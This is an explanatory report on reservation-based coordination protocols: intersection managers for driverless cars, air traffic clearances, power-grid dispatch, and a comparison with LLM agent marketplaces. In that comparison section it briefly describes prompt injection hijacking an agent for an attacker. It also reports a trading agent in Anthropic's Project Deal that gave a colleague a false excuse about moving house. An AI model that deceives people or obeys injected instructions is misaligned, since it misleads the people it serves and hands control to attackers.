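# Reservation-based coordination protocols as a testbed for safe multi-agent AI infrastructure

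## What is a reservation protocol, and who can break it?

A reservation protocol is a set of rules under which independent parties must be granted a shared resource before they use it. For example, *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) describes a protocol for driverless cars that replaces traffic lights with a program at each intersection, called the intersection manager. Another program, the driver agent, steers each car. Before the car reaches the intersection, its driver agent sends a request that includes when the car will arrive, how fast it will be going, how large it is and how hard it can brake. The manager works out the car's path and checks it against the space already reserved for other cars. If the path is clear, the manager confirms the request for those few seconds and sets conditions on speed. If not, it rejects the request,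 and the car slows down while its driver agent sends another. No car may enter without a confirmation. Once the car is across, its driver agent sends a "Done" message, and the manager can delete the reservation.

Dresner and Stone compare a reservation protocol to booking a hotel room. The guest gives the dates and the space needed, the clerk accepts or declines, and the guest doesn't need to know how the clerk decides.

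### The common pattern

In general, a reservation protocol has five steps: request, check against existing grants, grant or refusal, use, and release. A participant, which may be a vehicle, an airline, a power seller or a piece of software, makes the request. The coordinator is the body or program that grants or refuses it. A reservation is a grant that lets one participant use a stated part of the shared resource at a stated time.

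The check protects a safety invariant, a condition that must always be true. At the intersection, the invariant is that no two vehicles hold the same space at once. Short queues are desirable but not required, so a coordinator may give up some speed for other goals as long as it maintains the invariant.

Messages get lost, so the system also needs a fail-safe default, a state or action it falls back on that prevents missing information or a fault from causing harm. For Dresner and Stone's cars, the default is to stay out of the intersection. If the radio link drops a confirmation, the car does not enter. The manager cannot confirm that its message arrived, so it treats the space as taken. As a result, a patch of road stays empty and the car arrives perhaps ten seconds late. This works because waiting at the edge of an intersection is harmless. An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait, and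 a power grid cannot pause at all, so a good default is much harder to find in those systems.

Granting a reservation does not ensure that the car will follow it. Conformance monitoring means comparing what a participant does with what it reserved, while it does it. Dresner and Stone want the manager to learn of any violation as soon as possible, and they suggest crash sensors in the cars or cameras at the junction. In their simulations, they assumed that a crashed car signals at once. Driver agents gain nothing by sending a "Done" message, so the protocol makes it optional, and the manager can infer little when one is missing.

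When money is involved, there is one more step, settlement, which determines payments and charges after delivery is measured. Power markets could not run without settlement, but the 2008 intersection has none because nobody pays to cross.

### Selfish, faulty and adversarial participants

Dresner and Stone's safety goal is that vehicles never collide in the intersection as long as they follow the protocol, except in cases of gross malfunction or events such as natural disasters. A participant can fall outside this goal for quite different reasons.

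A selfish participant reports and acts for its own gain, whether that means following the rules or breaking them. For example, a power plant's owner might ignore an instruction to raise output because the fuel would cost more than the electricity earns. A faulty participant unintentionally fails to do what it reserved, as when a car's tyre bursts halfway across the junction. An adversarial participant wants to cause harm or disruption, even if it suffers too. Dresner and Stone give the example of a suicidal driver who steers into oncoming traffic, and they concede that no intersection design, including traffic lights, can rule this out.

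The distinction matters because a remedy for one kind of failure may not work for another. A fine can deter a selfish owner, but it cannot stop a tyre from failing and does little to deter a driver who has already accepted dying. Spare capacity, such as wider gaps between cars or power plants on standby, absorbs faults well enough when they occur at random and mostly one at a time, but an attacker can choose the moment when there is least of it. Spare capacity can also encourage selfishness, because a seller who knows that somebody else will cover any shortfall has less reason to keep its promise unless it must pay for what it fails to deliver.

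The coordinator often can't tell which kind of participant it is dealing with, because it sees only the shortfall. PJM, which operates the grid across a large part of the eastern United States, may impose financial penalties on generators that ignore its instructions. When equipment breaks down, which the industry calls a forced outage, PJM's dispatchers call on reserves to fill the gap. But a plant that delivers nothing produces the same meter reading whether its boiler has cracked or its owner has chosen not to run it, and an owner who made that choice has an obvious motive to report a breakdown.

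### Roads, air and power

On the road, an intersection manager grants each car a reservation for particular patches of the intersection at particular moments. This is the least tested of the three systems, and intersection managers still exist mostly in simulation. Dresner and Stone simulated theirs on a 250-metre square of road. They expected the first driverless cars to have to obey ordinary lights and signs, and they found little gain over traffic lights while many drivers were still human. Their results are precise, but they describe simulated cars whose driver agents Dresner and Stone wrote themselves.

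In the air, the reservation is called a clearance. *ATC Clearance*, in the aviation safety encyclopaedia SKYbrary, defines it as an authorization to proceed under conditions that an air traffic control unit specifies. A typical clearance names the aircraft, the route, the height and the point where the permission ends, and it may carry an expiry time. If traffic does not permit a change that a pilot requests, the controller answers "UNABLE" and, where possible, offers an alternative. The crew reads the important parts back aloud so that the controller can catch mistakes, whereas Dresner and Stone's cars use digital signatures to check messages. Pilots may depart from a clearance only in an emergency or after obtaining an amended one. The system runs at national scale every day. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2026) counted more than 17 million flights in 2025 and 56,676 on the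 busiest day, 17 July.

The guarantee is limited, though, because a coordinator can check a request only against what it knows about. *Air Traffic Clearance*, 123ATC's copy of the FAA's glossary entry, gives the purpose of a clearance as preventing collision between "known aircraft". According to SKYbrary, in one class of controlled airspace, aircraft flying on instruments need a clearance but aircraft flying by sight do not, so a flight with a reservation can share the airspace with others that have none.

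On the power grid, the scarce resource is a place in the production schedule. About two-thirds of US electricity consumers live in regions with a non-profit grid operator, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). The operator's task, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), is to keep supply and demand continuously in balance and deliver power reliably at the lowest possible cost. The day before delivery, plant owners offer to produce electricity for each hour. The operator picks the cheapest mix that meets the expected demand, and FERC explains that the results become a financial commitment. On the day, the operator revises the plan every few minutes, and a second, real-time market settles the differences from the schedule.

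Grid dispatch is a reservation system only in a loose sense. A plant asks for a slot and the operator grants or refuses it, but the operator also gives orders. PJM, for example, sends generators a signal that states how many megawatts they should be producing, and expects them to follow it. A granted slot also obliges the plant to use it. If a car never uses its slot, a patch of road stays empty, but if a power plant never uses its slot, another plant has to make up the missing supply at once.

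### Agents that trade for people

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to write, answer questions and plan in ordinary language. An LLM agent is a program in which such a model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, such as a web browser or a payment service. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) distinguishes agents from older automation, such as a conventional booking program, which follows steps a programmer fixed in advance. In an agent, the model decides what to do. Besides the model and its tools, an agent has a memory and guardrails meant to block dangerous actions. The paper also distinguishes closed groups of agents, which one organisation controls, from open systems, where agents from many developers meet.

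An agent economy is an open setting in which many AI agents buy, sell, negotiate and perform tasks for different owners. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two personal assistants that try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date through a third agent. The assistants might bid against each other, or one might give way in return for a payment that it can spend on its user's more urgent requests. The problem is very like the intersection's, because two claimants want one room on one date. *The Agent Economy* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for a future in which agents own assets and enter binding agreements independently of any human operator. For the comparison with roads and grids, it is enough that agents spend their owners' money.

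In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each and an agent, built on its Claude models, to trade real goods for them. Each agent learned from a short interview what its owner wanted to sell and buy, then posted offers and haggled in an office chat channel. No human approved any deal, and the agents had no ready-made protocol for negotiation. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods. One agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already owned. The experiment is good evidence that agents can trade this way, but it tells us little about trading among strangers, because the participants were colleagues who had volunteered and Anthropic did not try to make the market competitive or hostile.

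Commercial use is growing from a low base. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Visa and OpenAI announced plans for agents that pay within spending caps and merchant restrictions set by the user. The product that followed in November requires a security check for every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) says that the user reviews the items and the total, then approves them with, for example, a fingerprint. This is a fail-safe default in the sense above, since no purchase happens without the user's approval. It is meant to be temporary, as Steele adds that the goal is to give agents more control eventually.

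There are reasons to be cautious about AI shopping agents. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a trial in which Visa told 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Each agent made 15 shopping trips, and only 57% of the trips produced a purchase or suggestion that suited the shopper. Only 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them, and AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that retailers disagree about whether to admit other companies' agents, and that Amazon blocks them. Negotiation between agents has gone further in research than in shops. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, cites one international competition that ran more than 180,000 negotiations between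 AI agents.

### Why compare them

The coordinator of an intersection does not control the cars and cannot see inside them. Dresner and Stone built their manager to work with any driver agent that follows the protocol, regardless of its maker or goals. A marketplace of LLM agents is in much the same position. Different people and organisations control the agents, so, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, perhaps nobody can observe the state of the whole system. They add that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so real-time human oversight will often be impossible and safeguards have to be in place beforehand. The agents' own judgment looks like a poor substitute for those safeguards. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), which reports experiments on LLM agents competing for a resource of limited capacity, concludes that their reasoning alone is insufficient where an overload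 would be dangerous.

The comparison is imperfect in at least two ways. An LLM agent's behaviour can be hard to place in one of the three categories. During Project Deal, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog apologised for its slow reply, saying it had been busy moving house. This was false, and nothing suggests that the agent stood to gain from it. On the road, a false report would suggest a selfish or hostile driver, but this one looks like a fault. An agent can also change category in the middle of a task. Wibowo and Polyzos describe prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that makes the model disregard its original instructions, so that an honest owner's agent acts for the attacker.

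The other difficulty is recognizing a violation. A camera over an intersection can show that a car has left its reserved space, but people may not notice when an agent gets them a worse deal. In two of Project Deal's four parallel markets, Anthropic secretly gave some employees a weaker model, and those agents got measurably worse prices. One sold a broken folding bike for $38, while the stronger model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Yet employees rated the deals as equally fair with either model. Of the 28 people who had the weaker model in one of those markets and the stronger model in the other, 11 ranked the weaker model's results higher.

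## How does an intersection manager allocate space to vehicles?

The intersection manager is the easiest coordinator to analyze because its designers published every message it can send and the rule behind every answer. Dresner and Stone's *Multiagent Traffic Management* (2004) described a first version in which cars could not turn or change speed inside the intersection. The 2008 design allows both. It also separates the protocol, which specifies the messages that cars and the manager may exchange, from the policy, which determines which cars get space. The manager could therefore imitate a traffic light or switch policies during the day without changing the kinds of messages cars send.

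### The messages

A driver agent may send four kinds of message. A Request has 15 fields, including the car's arrival time, speed, size and braking power. It also includes the car's lane, the turn it will make, the position of its axles and how fast its front wheels can turn, which the manager needs to work out the car's exact path. Another field marks an emergency vehicle on a call. A Change-Request adds the number of the reservation the car wants to exchange. The agent sends Cancel to give up a reservation and Done to report that the car has finished crossing.

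The intersection manager can send four types of message. Confirm grants a reservation and sets its terms: when to arrive, how early or late the car may be, which lane to use, what speed to arrive at, and how to accelerate once inside. A Confirm may contain a counter-offer instead of the terms the car requested, and the counter-offer binds the car unless it cancels. Reject refuses a request, and Acknowledge answers a Cancel or a Done. Emergency-Stop, which the manager may send only after a collision or similar event, tells cars to stay out of the intersection if they can still stop in time.

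Dresner (2009) revised the list of messages in the doctoral thesis *Autonomous Intersection Management*. A Request can now hold several proposals in order of preference. A Reject gives one of 12 reasons, such as "no clear path" or an arrival time already in the past, and the time when the manager will consider another request. Done, which had been optional, is now compulsory.

### The grid and the simulated crossing

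The main policy is first come, first served. The manager divides the intersection into a grid of n × n tiles. When a Request arrives, it simulates the car's journey in steps of a fraction of a second, noting which tiles the car would occupy at each step. If another vehicle has already reserved any of those tiles for the same moment, the manager rejects the request. Otherwise, it reserves each tile only for the moments when the car needs it and sends a Confirm.

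The manager tries at most two journeys per request. In the first, the car accelerates as hard as it can from the moment it enters. If that fails, the manager tries a constant speed, but only for cars arriving at about 10 metres per second or faster, since a slower car would hold its tiles for too long. The 2004 version allowed only constant speed and could break down in heavy traffic. A car that had slowed down after a refusal had to cross at that low speed, so it held its tiles longer and forced the next car to slow down even more. Eventually the reservations became so long that they overflowed the computer's memory.

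Dresner reasons that two cars can never occupy the same space because each tile can be beneath only one car at a time. This holds if the cars obey the protocol and none moves so fast that an overlap occurs between two steps of the simulation. With steps of a fiftieth of a second, a car at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) moves half a metre per step, so the second condition is easy to meet.

A single tile admits one car at a time, and a finer grid admits more. In the 2004 simulations of a road with two lanes each way, the average delay was 0.109 seconds with a 2 × 2 grid, 0.131 seconds with a 3 × 3 grid, and 0.043 seconds with a 4 × 4 grid. The 3 × 3 grid did worse than the 2 × 2 because an odd grid has a middle row that cars going in opposite directions both need, although their paths never cross. Finer grids also require more computation, which grows with the square of n for an n × n grid.

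Under "first come, first served", the manager considers requests in the order they arrive, but cars may cross in a different order. Zhong, Nejad and Lee (2020) give an example in their survey of the field, *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management*. The manager grants the first car a reservation, refuses the second because it conflicts with the first, and accepts the third, which conflicts with neither and so crosses before the second. Zhong and colleagues found that most research used this policy, despite some known faults. A single car from a side street has the same priority as each car in a column on the main road, and it can break up the column. An approach with more lanes tends to get more of the intersection, because more of its cars are at the front of a queue and able to request a reservation.

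An intersection manager can also allocate space without tiles. Some designs in the survey admit one car at a time to the whole intersection. Others reserve only the points where two paths cross, and an ordinary four-way intersection has 16 of these. The most flexible designs let cars take any path that avoids a collision, even through the oncoming lanes, but they require a great deal of computation.

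### When a message is lost

The treatment of a lost Confirm follows from a general rule that each sender assumes whichever outcome calls for more caution. A driver agent assumes that its Request did not arrive, and a manager assumes that its Confirm did.

| Message | Sender | What happens if it is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Driver agent | No Confirm follows, so the car stays out and asks again |
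| Change-Request | Driver agent | The car keeps its old reservation |
| Cancel | Driver agent | The space stays booked and goes unused |
| Done | Driver agent | The manager keeps a record that it no longer needs |
| Confirm | Manager | The space stays booked, and the car stays out and asks again |
| Reject | Manager | The car asks again |
| Acknowledge | Manager | Nothing changes on the road |
| Emergency-Stop | Manager | The car carries on with its reservation, so the manager keeps repeating the message |

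If a car misses its Confirm message, its first booking stays in the grid. That booking does not block the car's second request, because the manager checks only for tiles that other vehicles hold, but it does prevent other vehicles from reserving the same tiles for the same times.

The written rules seem to leave a gap. When the manager grants a Change-Request, it immediately releases the tiles of the old reservation. If that Confirm is lost, the car has a record of only the old reservation, and the rules require it to follow the latest Confirm it has received. It could then drive through tiles that are now reserved for another car. Dresner and Stone state that lost messages cannot cause collisions, but they do not discuss this case. The manager could close the gap by holding both sets of tiles until the car has crossed, but this would leave more of the road empty.

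Dresner's design for quiet intersections, which has no manager, shows how much the safety guarantee depends on one. Each car broadcasts a claim to cross between two stated times, and every car applies the same priority rules to the claims it has heard. A car that hears nothing assumes the road is clear, whereas under a manager it would stay out of the intersection. If it has missed another car's claim, the two may collide. To reduce this risk, Dresner requires each car to broadcast its claim repeatedly for at least half a second before it enters, and has cars relay each other's messages. These measures make a total failure unlikely, but Dresner concedes that the system has broken its safety properties whenever one car fails to detect another, whether or not they crash.

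### Why a grant is final

The manager cannot take a reservation back. Before giving the tiles to another car, it would need the first car to confirm that it had received the revocation. Driver agents would have no incentive to confirm, as Dresner and Stone point out, because a car that stayed silent would keep its slot. A grant therefore stands until the car uses it or cancels it, even if an ambulance arrives in the meantime. After a collision, the manager can refuse all new requests and broadcast Emergency-Stop, but it has to assume that no car has received the message.

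When an intersection manager changes policy, it must still honor the reservations it has already granted. Dresner's manager records the latest time any car admitted under the old policy could still be in the intersection, and applies the new policy only to cars arriving after that. The simplest alternative would be to refuse every request until the intersection was empty.

### Two rules against congestion

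A driver agent that has just received a refusal may ask again immediately, and it will probably get the same answer. Each attempt can cost the manager two simulated crossings. So after refusing a request at time t, the manager will not consider another from that car until

t + min(0.5, (tₐ − t)/2)

where tₐ is the proposed arrival time and all times are in seconds. A car more than a second away waits half a second. A nearer car waits half of its remaining time, and a car standing at the line can ask as often as it likes. This saves computation and also gives the nearest cars the most chances. (The printed pseudocode has the comparison backwards and would turn cars away once their wait was over. The text gives the rule correctly.)

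The second rule addresses a problem from early tests, in which a busy lane stayed jammed even after the simulator had stopped adding cars to it. Cars further back, expecting to speed up soon, had reserved tiles that the front car needed. Because the front car was in their way, they had to cancel their reservations, and then the same thing could happen again.

Ideally, no car would get a reservation before the car in front of it. But the cars do not report their positions, so the manager estimates each car's distance from its request:

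d = vₐ(tₐ − t)

where vₐ is the speed at which the car expects to arrive. For each lane the manager keeps a limit, which starts at infinity. It refuses any request from beyond the limit without simulating it. If a request from within the limit fails, the limit shrinks to that car's distance, unless it is already smaller. If one succeeds, the limit returns to infinity.

Suppose that at t = 100 seconds, car A requests a reservation to arrive at 104 seconds, travelling at 12 metres per second. Its estimated distance is 12 × 4 = 48 metres. Another vehicle has reserved one of the tiles A needs, so the manager rejects the request and sets the lane's limit to 48 metres. A must wait until 100 + min(0.5, 2) = 100.5 to try again. At 100.2, car B, which is behind A, requests to arrive at 105.2 at 14 metres per second. Its estimated distance is 14 × 5 = 70 metres, which is over the limit, so the manager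 rejects the request immediately and B must wait until 100.7. At 100.5, A has slowed a little and requests to arrive at 104.3 at 11 metres per second. Its estimated distance is now 11 × 3.8 = 41.8 metres, which is within the limit, and its path is clear. The manager grants the reservation and resets the limit to infinity, and B may try again at 100.7.

The estimate is crude because it assumes every car is already moving at its arrival speed. This error is useful, since it overestimates the distance for cars that plan to accelerate, which are the ones that cause the jam. A car stopped at the line gets a distance of zero, so no car behind it can get in first. The estimate depends on cars reporting their times and speeds honestly, and Dresner and Stone think they have no incentive to misstate them.

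A driver agent that has had to cancel a reservation becomes "pessimistic" and books as if it will stay at its current speed. When the road ahead clears, it becomes "optimistic" and asks for an earlier slot. In moderate traffic, this cut the average number of messages from about 561 to about 6. These figures follow the paper's text because the row labels in its table seem to be swapped.

### Room for error

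Cars never arrive exactly when and where planned, so the manager reserves more space than each car occupies. A fixed margin on every side keeps cars apart, but a wider margin lets fewer through. Treating each car as ten times its real size, for example, would prevent any two from coming close but let hardly any cross. A wide fixed margin also blocks cars in neighbouring lanes whose paths could never meet.

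A margin in time works better. The manager allows for the car being slightly early or late by keeping each tile free for a short time before and after the planned moment. The protected distance ahead of and behind the car then grows in proportion to its speed. For example, an allowance of 0.2 seconds either way protects 5 metres ahead and behind at 25 metres per second, but only 1 metre at 5 metres per second. A time margin doesn't protect against a car drifting sideways, so Dresner and Stone combine it with a small fixed margin.

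Cars leaving the intersection need more room. A fast car may come out right behind one that has just made a slow turn, without enough distance to brake. A gap of a second or more around every tile would prevent this, but it would also rule out the near misses that make the system efficient, so the manager applies the long gap only to the tiles along the edge. Inside, cars may pass very close to one another, and the driver agents ignore their own sensor readings of other cars, because a planned near miss looks the same as an imminent crash. The cars therefore rely heavily on the grid to keep them apart, which becomes dangerous when one breaks down.

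### How much time it saves

The 2004 simulations covered a million steps, or about five and a half hours. In very light traffic, with a car arriving from each direction about every 20 seconds, Dresner and Stone compared reservations with a traffic light on a 20-second cycle. On single-lane roads, the delay with reservations averaged 0.016 seconds and reached at most 0.9 seconds, while the delay with the light averaged 5.8 seconds and reached at most 15.5. With six lanes each way, the average delay was 0.025 seconds with reservations and 5.4 seconds with the light. Dresner and Stone therefore claimed that the system can perform "two to three hundred times better" than traffic lights.

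Much of that ratio arises because a fixed light delays cars even when the road is empty. If the light has a cycle of P seconds and is green for a fraction α of it, a car has a 1 − α chance of meeting a red light and then waits (1 − α)P/2 on average, so the expected delay is (1 − α)²P/2. For a 20-second cycle that is green 45% of the time, this is about 3 seconds, not counting any delay from other cars, braking or accelerating.

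In heavy traffic, when the simulator tried to add about one car per second from each direction, traffic lights with cycles of 10, 30 and 50 seconds were all past their capacity. The reservation system with a 2 × 2 grid still added less than a tenth of a second to the average journey.

Dresner and Stone then tested the full design with three lanes each way, a speed limit of 25 metres per second, a 24 × 24 grid and one car in ten turning. Each setting ran for at least half an hour of simulated time. They compared the results with an ideal in which the manager accepts every request and cars can pass through one another. The average delay reached 0.35 seconds in the heaviest traffic and was never more than a second above the ideal. Under a stop-sign policy, which requires a car to stop before it can reserve, the delay was about 3 seconds above the ideal in light traffic and grew as traffic increased.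 Real stop signs would probably do worse, since human drivers judge gaps less precisely than the manager.

The simulations make a good case that reservations beat fixed-cycle lights when every car is automated, but the size of the advantage could be very different on a real street. The simulated cars arrived at random, which suits reservations. On real roads, one light can release cars in a bunch that reaches the next light on green, so Dresner warns that the figures are not an authoritative comparison. A first come, first served policy can break up these bunches, which strengthens the objection. The simulated lights also ran on fixed cycles, although adaptive lights were already in use, and Dresner and Stone cite an adaptive system that cut delays by a further 20% on average.

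According to Dresner, the simulator also left out tyres that slip, acceleration that varies with speed, pedestrians, driveways, and turn lanes that begin just before the intersection. It could add errors to the cars' sensors, but Dresner had not studied how these affected safety or delay. Dresner expects all these factors to change the numerical results but not the conclusion, and argues that wider margins can make up for an imperfect model of the car. That seems fair for sensor errors but is less convincing for pedestrians, because they do not send requests to the intersection manager.

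This simulator also leaves out computation time, and the omission is common. Zhong and colleagues found no study that set a deadline for computing when each vehicle may go. A car travelling at 90 km/h covers 25 metres for every second the manager spends computing.

### Tests on real vehicles

Early physical tests were small. Dresner and Stone describe a 2003 project in which robots 30 centimetres across, and later two-seat vehicles with a top speed of 30 km/h, crossed one at a time, as if the intersection were a single tile. The vehicles cooperated with one another without a central manager. By 2009, according to Dresner, a real driverless car had crossed a real intersection while avoiding cars that existed only in the simulator, so a mistake could not cause a crash.

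In *Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches*, Klimke, Mertens and colleagues (2024) drove three prototype automated cars in public traffic, among human drivers who received no instructions. To their knowledge, nobody had tested cooperative planners that way before. A server sent each automated car time windows for passing up to two points on its route, one at the entry to the intersection and one at the exit. One of the two planners revised its plan five times a second, taking well under 200 milliseconds each time. The scheme is looser than Dresner and Stone's. The server could ask a car to give way where it had priority, but each car remained responsible for checking that it could safely comply. The three-car test shows that the method can work on a road, but the statistics on time saved come from simulation, where a few automated cars among human drivers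 brought noticeable gains and slightly more close encounters.

Other groups use model cars because crashes cost little. *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an intersection that sent five connected cars instructions to pass or yield, and then managed four of them together with a human-controlled car.

The physical system closest to the 2008 design is a track in Italy, described in *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (Farina, Todisco and colleagues, 2026). Four half-metre cars drove round a figure of eight at up to 1 metre per second. The crossing consists of four square zones, and only one car may occupy a zone at a time. A car proposes a path and speed, and the controller replies with the times at which each zone is available. If the proposal fits those times, the car has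 its reservation; otherwise, it must propose again. The exchange usually ends after a few rounds because the controller can only move the times later.

The cars ran for more than an hour without a collision, until their batteries ran out. Earlier field trials were much shorter, typically involving two or three vehicles and a single crossing. However, each car repeated the same route on a closed track, and Farina and colleagues did not compare delays with those at a traffic light. Their fail-safe default is cruder than the one from 2008. If a car leaves the approach zone without an agreed plan, the controller suspends all scheduling and every car stops. This happened rarely, and usually because one car's battery had run flat.

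## What happens when a vehicle breaks down or cannot follow the protocol?

A car that breaks down before it reaches the intersection does little harm, because the tiles it reserved go unused. A breakdown inside the intersection is far more dangerous, because the other cars pass close by without watching one another, and no reasonable safety margin covers a burst tyre or failed brakes. Dresner and Stone (2008) simulated the aftermath of such a breakdown in *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles*.

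### The crash experiments

In each run, the simulator picked a random point in the intersection and drew a north–south line and an east–west line through it. The first car to cross either line crashed, stopping instantly and staying there. Any car that touched a crashed car crashed too. The simulation continued for another 60 seconds, and Dresner and Stone averaged the number of crashed cars over many runs.

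To keep the intersection full, the experiments ran traffic near its capacity, at 5 cars per second in total with three lanes each way and 10 with six. They compared three intersection managers. The first ignored the crash and kept granting reservations. The second refused all new requests but sent no warning. The third refused requests and also broadcast the Emergency-Stop message repeatedly. Because some cars might miss the broadcast, the experiments varied the share that received it.

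| Manager's response | 3 lanes | 6 lanes | 3 lanes, 5% human drivers | 6 lanes, 5% human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 | 19.3 | 49.3 |
| Refuses new requests | 2.63 | 3.23 | 2.23 | 2.35 |
| Also broadcasts, 60% of cars receive it | 1.89 | 2.69 | 1.72 | 1.98 |
| Also broadcasts, all cars receive it | 1.36 | 1.77 | 1.22 | 1.50 |

The numbers are the average count of crashed cars per incident, including the car that the simulator stopped on purpose. With no response, cars kept driving into the wreckage until it filled the intersection and extended into the approach lanes. On the six-lane roads, cars were still colliding when the minute ended.

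Most of the improvement came from refusing new requests. With six lanes, refusal alone prevented about 88 of the 89 crashes that the full response prevented, and with three lanes it prevented 25 of 27. Refusal works so well because cars stay out by default unless they receive a confirmation, so the manager only has to stop sending confirmations and no message needs to get through. Cars that already hold reservations can still drive into the wreck, but there are few of them and they soon run out. No collision happened more than 15 seconds after the first crash in any run with refusal.

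The broadcast still matters to the people in those few cars. With six lanes, it cut the average number of crashes from 2.23 to 0.77, not counting the car that the simulator stopped. It also acts sooner than refusal, which makes no difference for about the first three seconds, until the first cars without reservations stop short of the line. As a rough measure of damage, Dresner and Stone added up the squares of the speeds at which cars hit something. Refusal reduced this total by a factor of more than 25, and the broadcast halved what remained.

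The figure of 90.9, however, describes cars programmed to ignore what their sensors detect in the intersection. A car that used its sensors would presumably brake for wreckage, so the huge improvement comes partly from reducing a danger that the reservation system itself creates.

### Why not stop every car?

Dresner and Stone first considered having every car brake as soon as it received the broadcast. They decided this would be less safe, because a car about to leave the intersection would stop inside it, where other cars could hit it. Making every car stop is especially wasteful when the broken-down car is at the edge of the intersection, where others are unlikely to hit it anyway.

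The safe action therefore depends on where a car is. A car that can still stop before the line does so, even if it has a reservation. A car already inside the intersection keeps going, but it responds to its sensors again and brakes if a collision seems imminent. The case against the all-stop rule seems sound, but it rests on reasoning because Dresner and Stone published no crash figures for that rule.

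Robotaxis have since shown how a stopped car can become a hazard, although they don't use intersection managers. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) says that Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check before going on. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested checks at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections and forced others to swerve around them. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could mean freeing them in a particular order.

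Similarly, an outage in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 affected at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Cars stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reported that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Nobody reported injuries, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of stopped cars being hit from behind. In both cities, many cars stopped at about the same time for a shared reason. The 2008 experiments don't cover this because each run began with a single breakdown.

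### How soon does the manager know?

The figures in the table assume that the crashed car signals at once and that the manager receives the signal. Refusing new reservations depends on this assumption as much as the broadcast does, because the manager will keep granting reservations until it detects the crash. If the car's radio has failed, or the car has not registered the collision, the manager might not detect the crash for several seconds.

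Dresner and Stone tested delays of one, three and five seconds. For short delays, each second did about as much harm as an extra 20% of cars missing the broadcast, and a five-second delay was about as bad as a broadcast that no car received. Even then, only three or four cars crashed with six lanes. With longer delays, the number of crashed cars rises towards the figures in the top row of the table.

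Detection remains a weak point in later research. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of how driverless cars can prepare for failures, found that most methods assume idealised fault detection, communication and control of the car. Other cars can help detect a silent breakdown. In *NWADE*, Kang, Yu and colleagues (2022) proposed that each car watch its neighbours and report any that leave their assigned paths. The manager checks the report before sending the other cars instructions for getting out.

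### Would the system be safer overall?

Dresner and Stone compared their results with ordinary traffic by assuming, conservatively, that an accident today involves only one vehicle. If an accident under the reservation system involves 3.23, the system does less damage overall only if accidents become rarer by at least

1 − 1/3.23 ≈ 0.69

or about 70%. They expected a much larger drop, because a 2002 report for the US Federal Highway Administration blamed driver error for more than 95% of accidents. If computers eliminated all of those, the remaining 5% would each involve 3.23 vehicles, for a total of about 16% of today's number. That is the basis for their claim that the system would reduce collisions at intersections by over 80%.

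The one-vehicle assumption works against Dresner and Stone's own system. If the average accident today involved two cars, the required drop would be only 38%. But the other assumptions favor it. The calculation assumes that faulty driving software causes no accidents, even though Dresner and Stone list software errors among the possible causes of a crash. It also assumes that the manager detects crashes immediately. If the manager never detected them, the figure of 90.9 would apply and accidents would have to become 99% rarer. Dresner and Stone also tested only one kind of failure, a dead stop, and left stuck accelerators, locked steering and failed brakes for later work. The 70% is best read as a target that a real system would have to meet, since the simulation didn't measure how often real driverless cars would fail.

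### Planning an escape in advance

Refusing reservations and broadcasting warnings do little for a car that is already too close to stop. In *Evasion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections* (2012), Au, Fok and colleagues describe a car that loses power in the middle of the intersection with another, car A, close behind. A has to swerve, but if it guesses wrongly about where a third car is going, it may hit that car. If a slow car is on its other side, A may be unable to avoid a collision.

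The proposed solution is to plan the escape before granting the reservation. When a request arrives, the manager simulates each failure on a list, such as a burst tyre, a stuck accelerator or a loss of power, at every moment of the car's crossing. For each case, it looks for a set of instructions that would keep the remaining cars from colliding. Each of those cars can either continue as planned or brake while steering in one of seven directions, up to 60 degrees to either side. The manager then reserves the tiles that the escape would need along with those for the normal crossing. Different escape plans may share tiles, because only one plan will be used at a time. If the manager can't find a plan for every failure on the list, it refuses the request.

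This extends the safety guarantee to cars inside the intersection, but it takes more computation and reserves more space. With eight options per car, the search may have to consider 8ⁿ combinations for n cars, which is about 33,000 for five cars and a billion for ten. Au and colleagues expected n to stay small, but they did not measure how much traffic the extra reservations would keep out.

The guarantee holds only if the failure is on the list, the manager detects it within a set time, and no second failure happens at nearly the same moment. Otherwise, the cars must improvise. Some cars may also collide before the plan starts, so the manager marks off a circle around the expected wreck and routes the others around it. The physical test used only two small robots. When the first stopped halfway across, the second ran into it. With evasion planning, the second turned left and avoided it.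 The first robot reported its own breakdown, so the test didn't show whether the manager could have detected it unaided.

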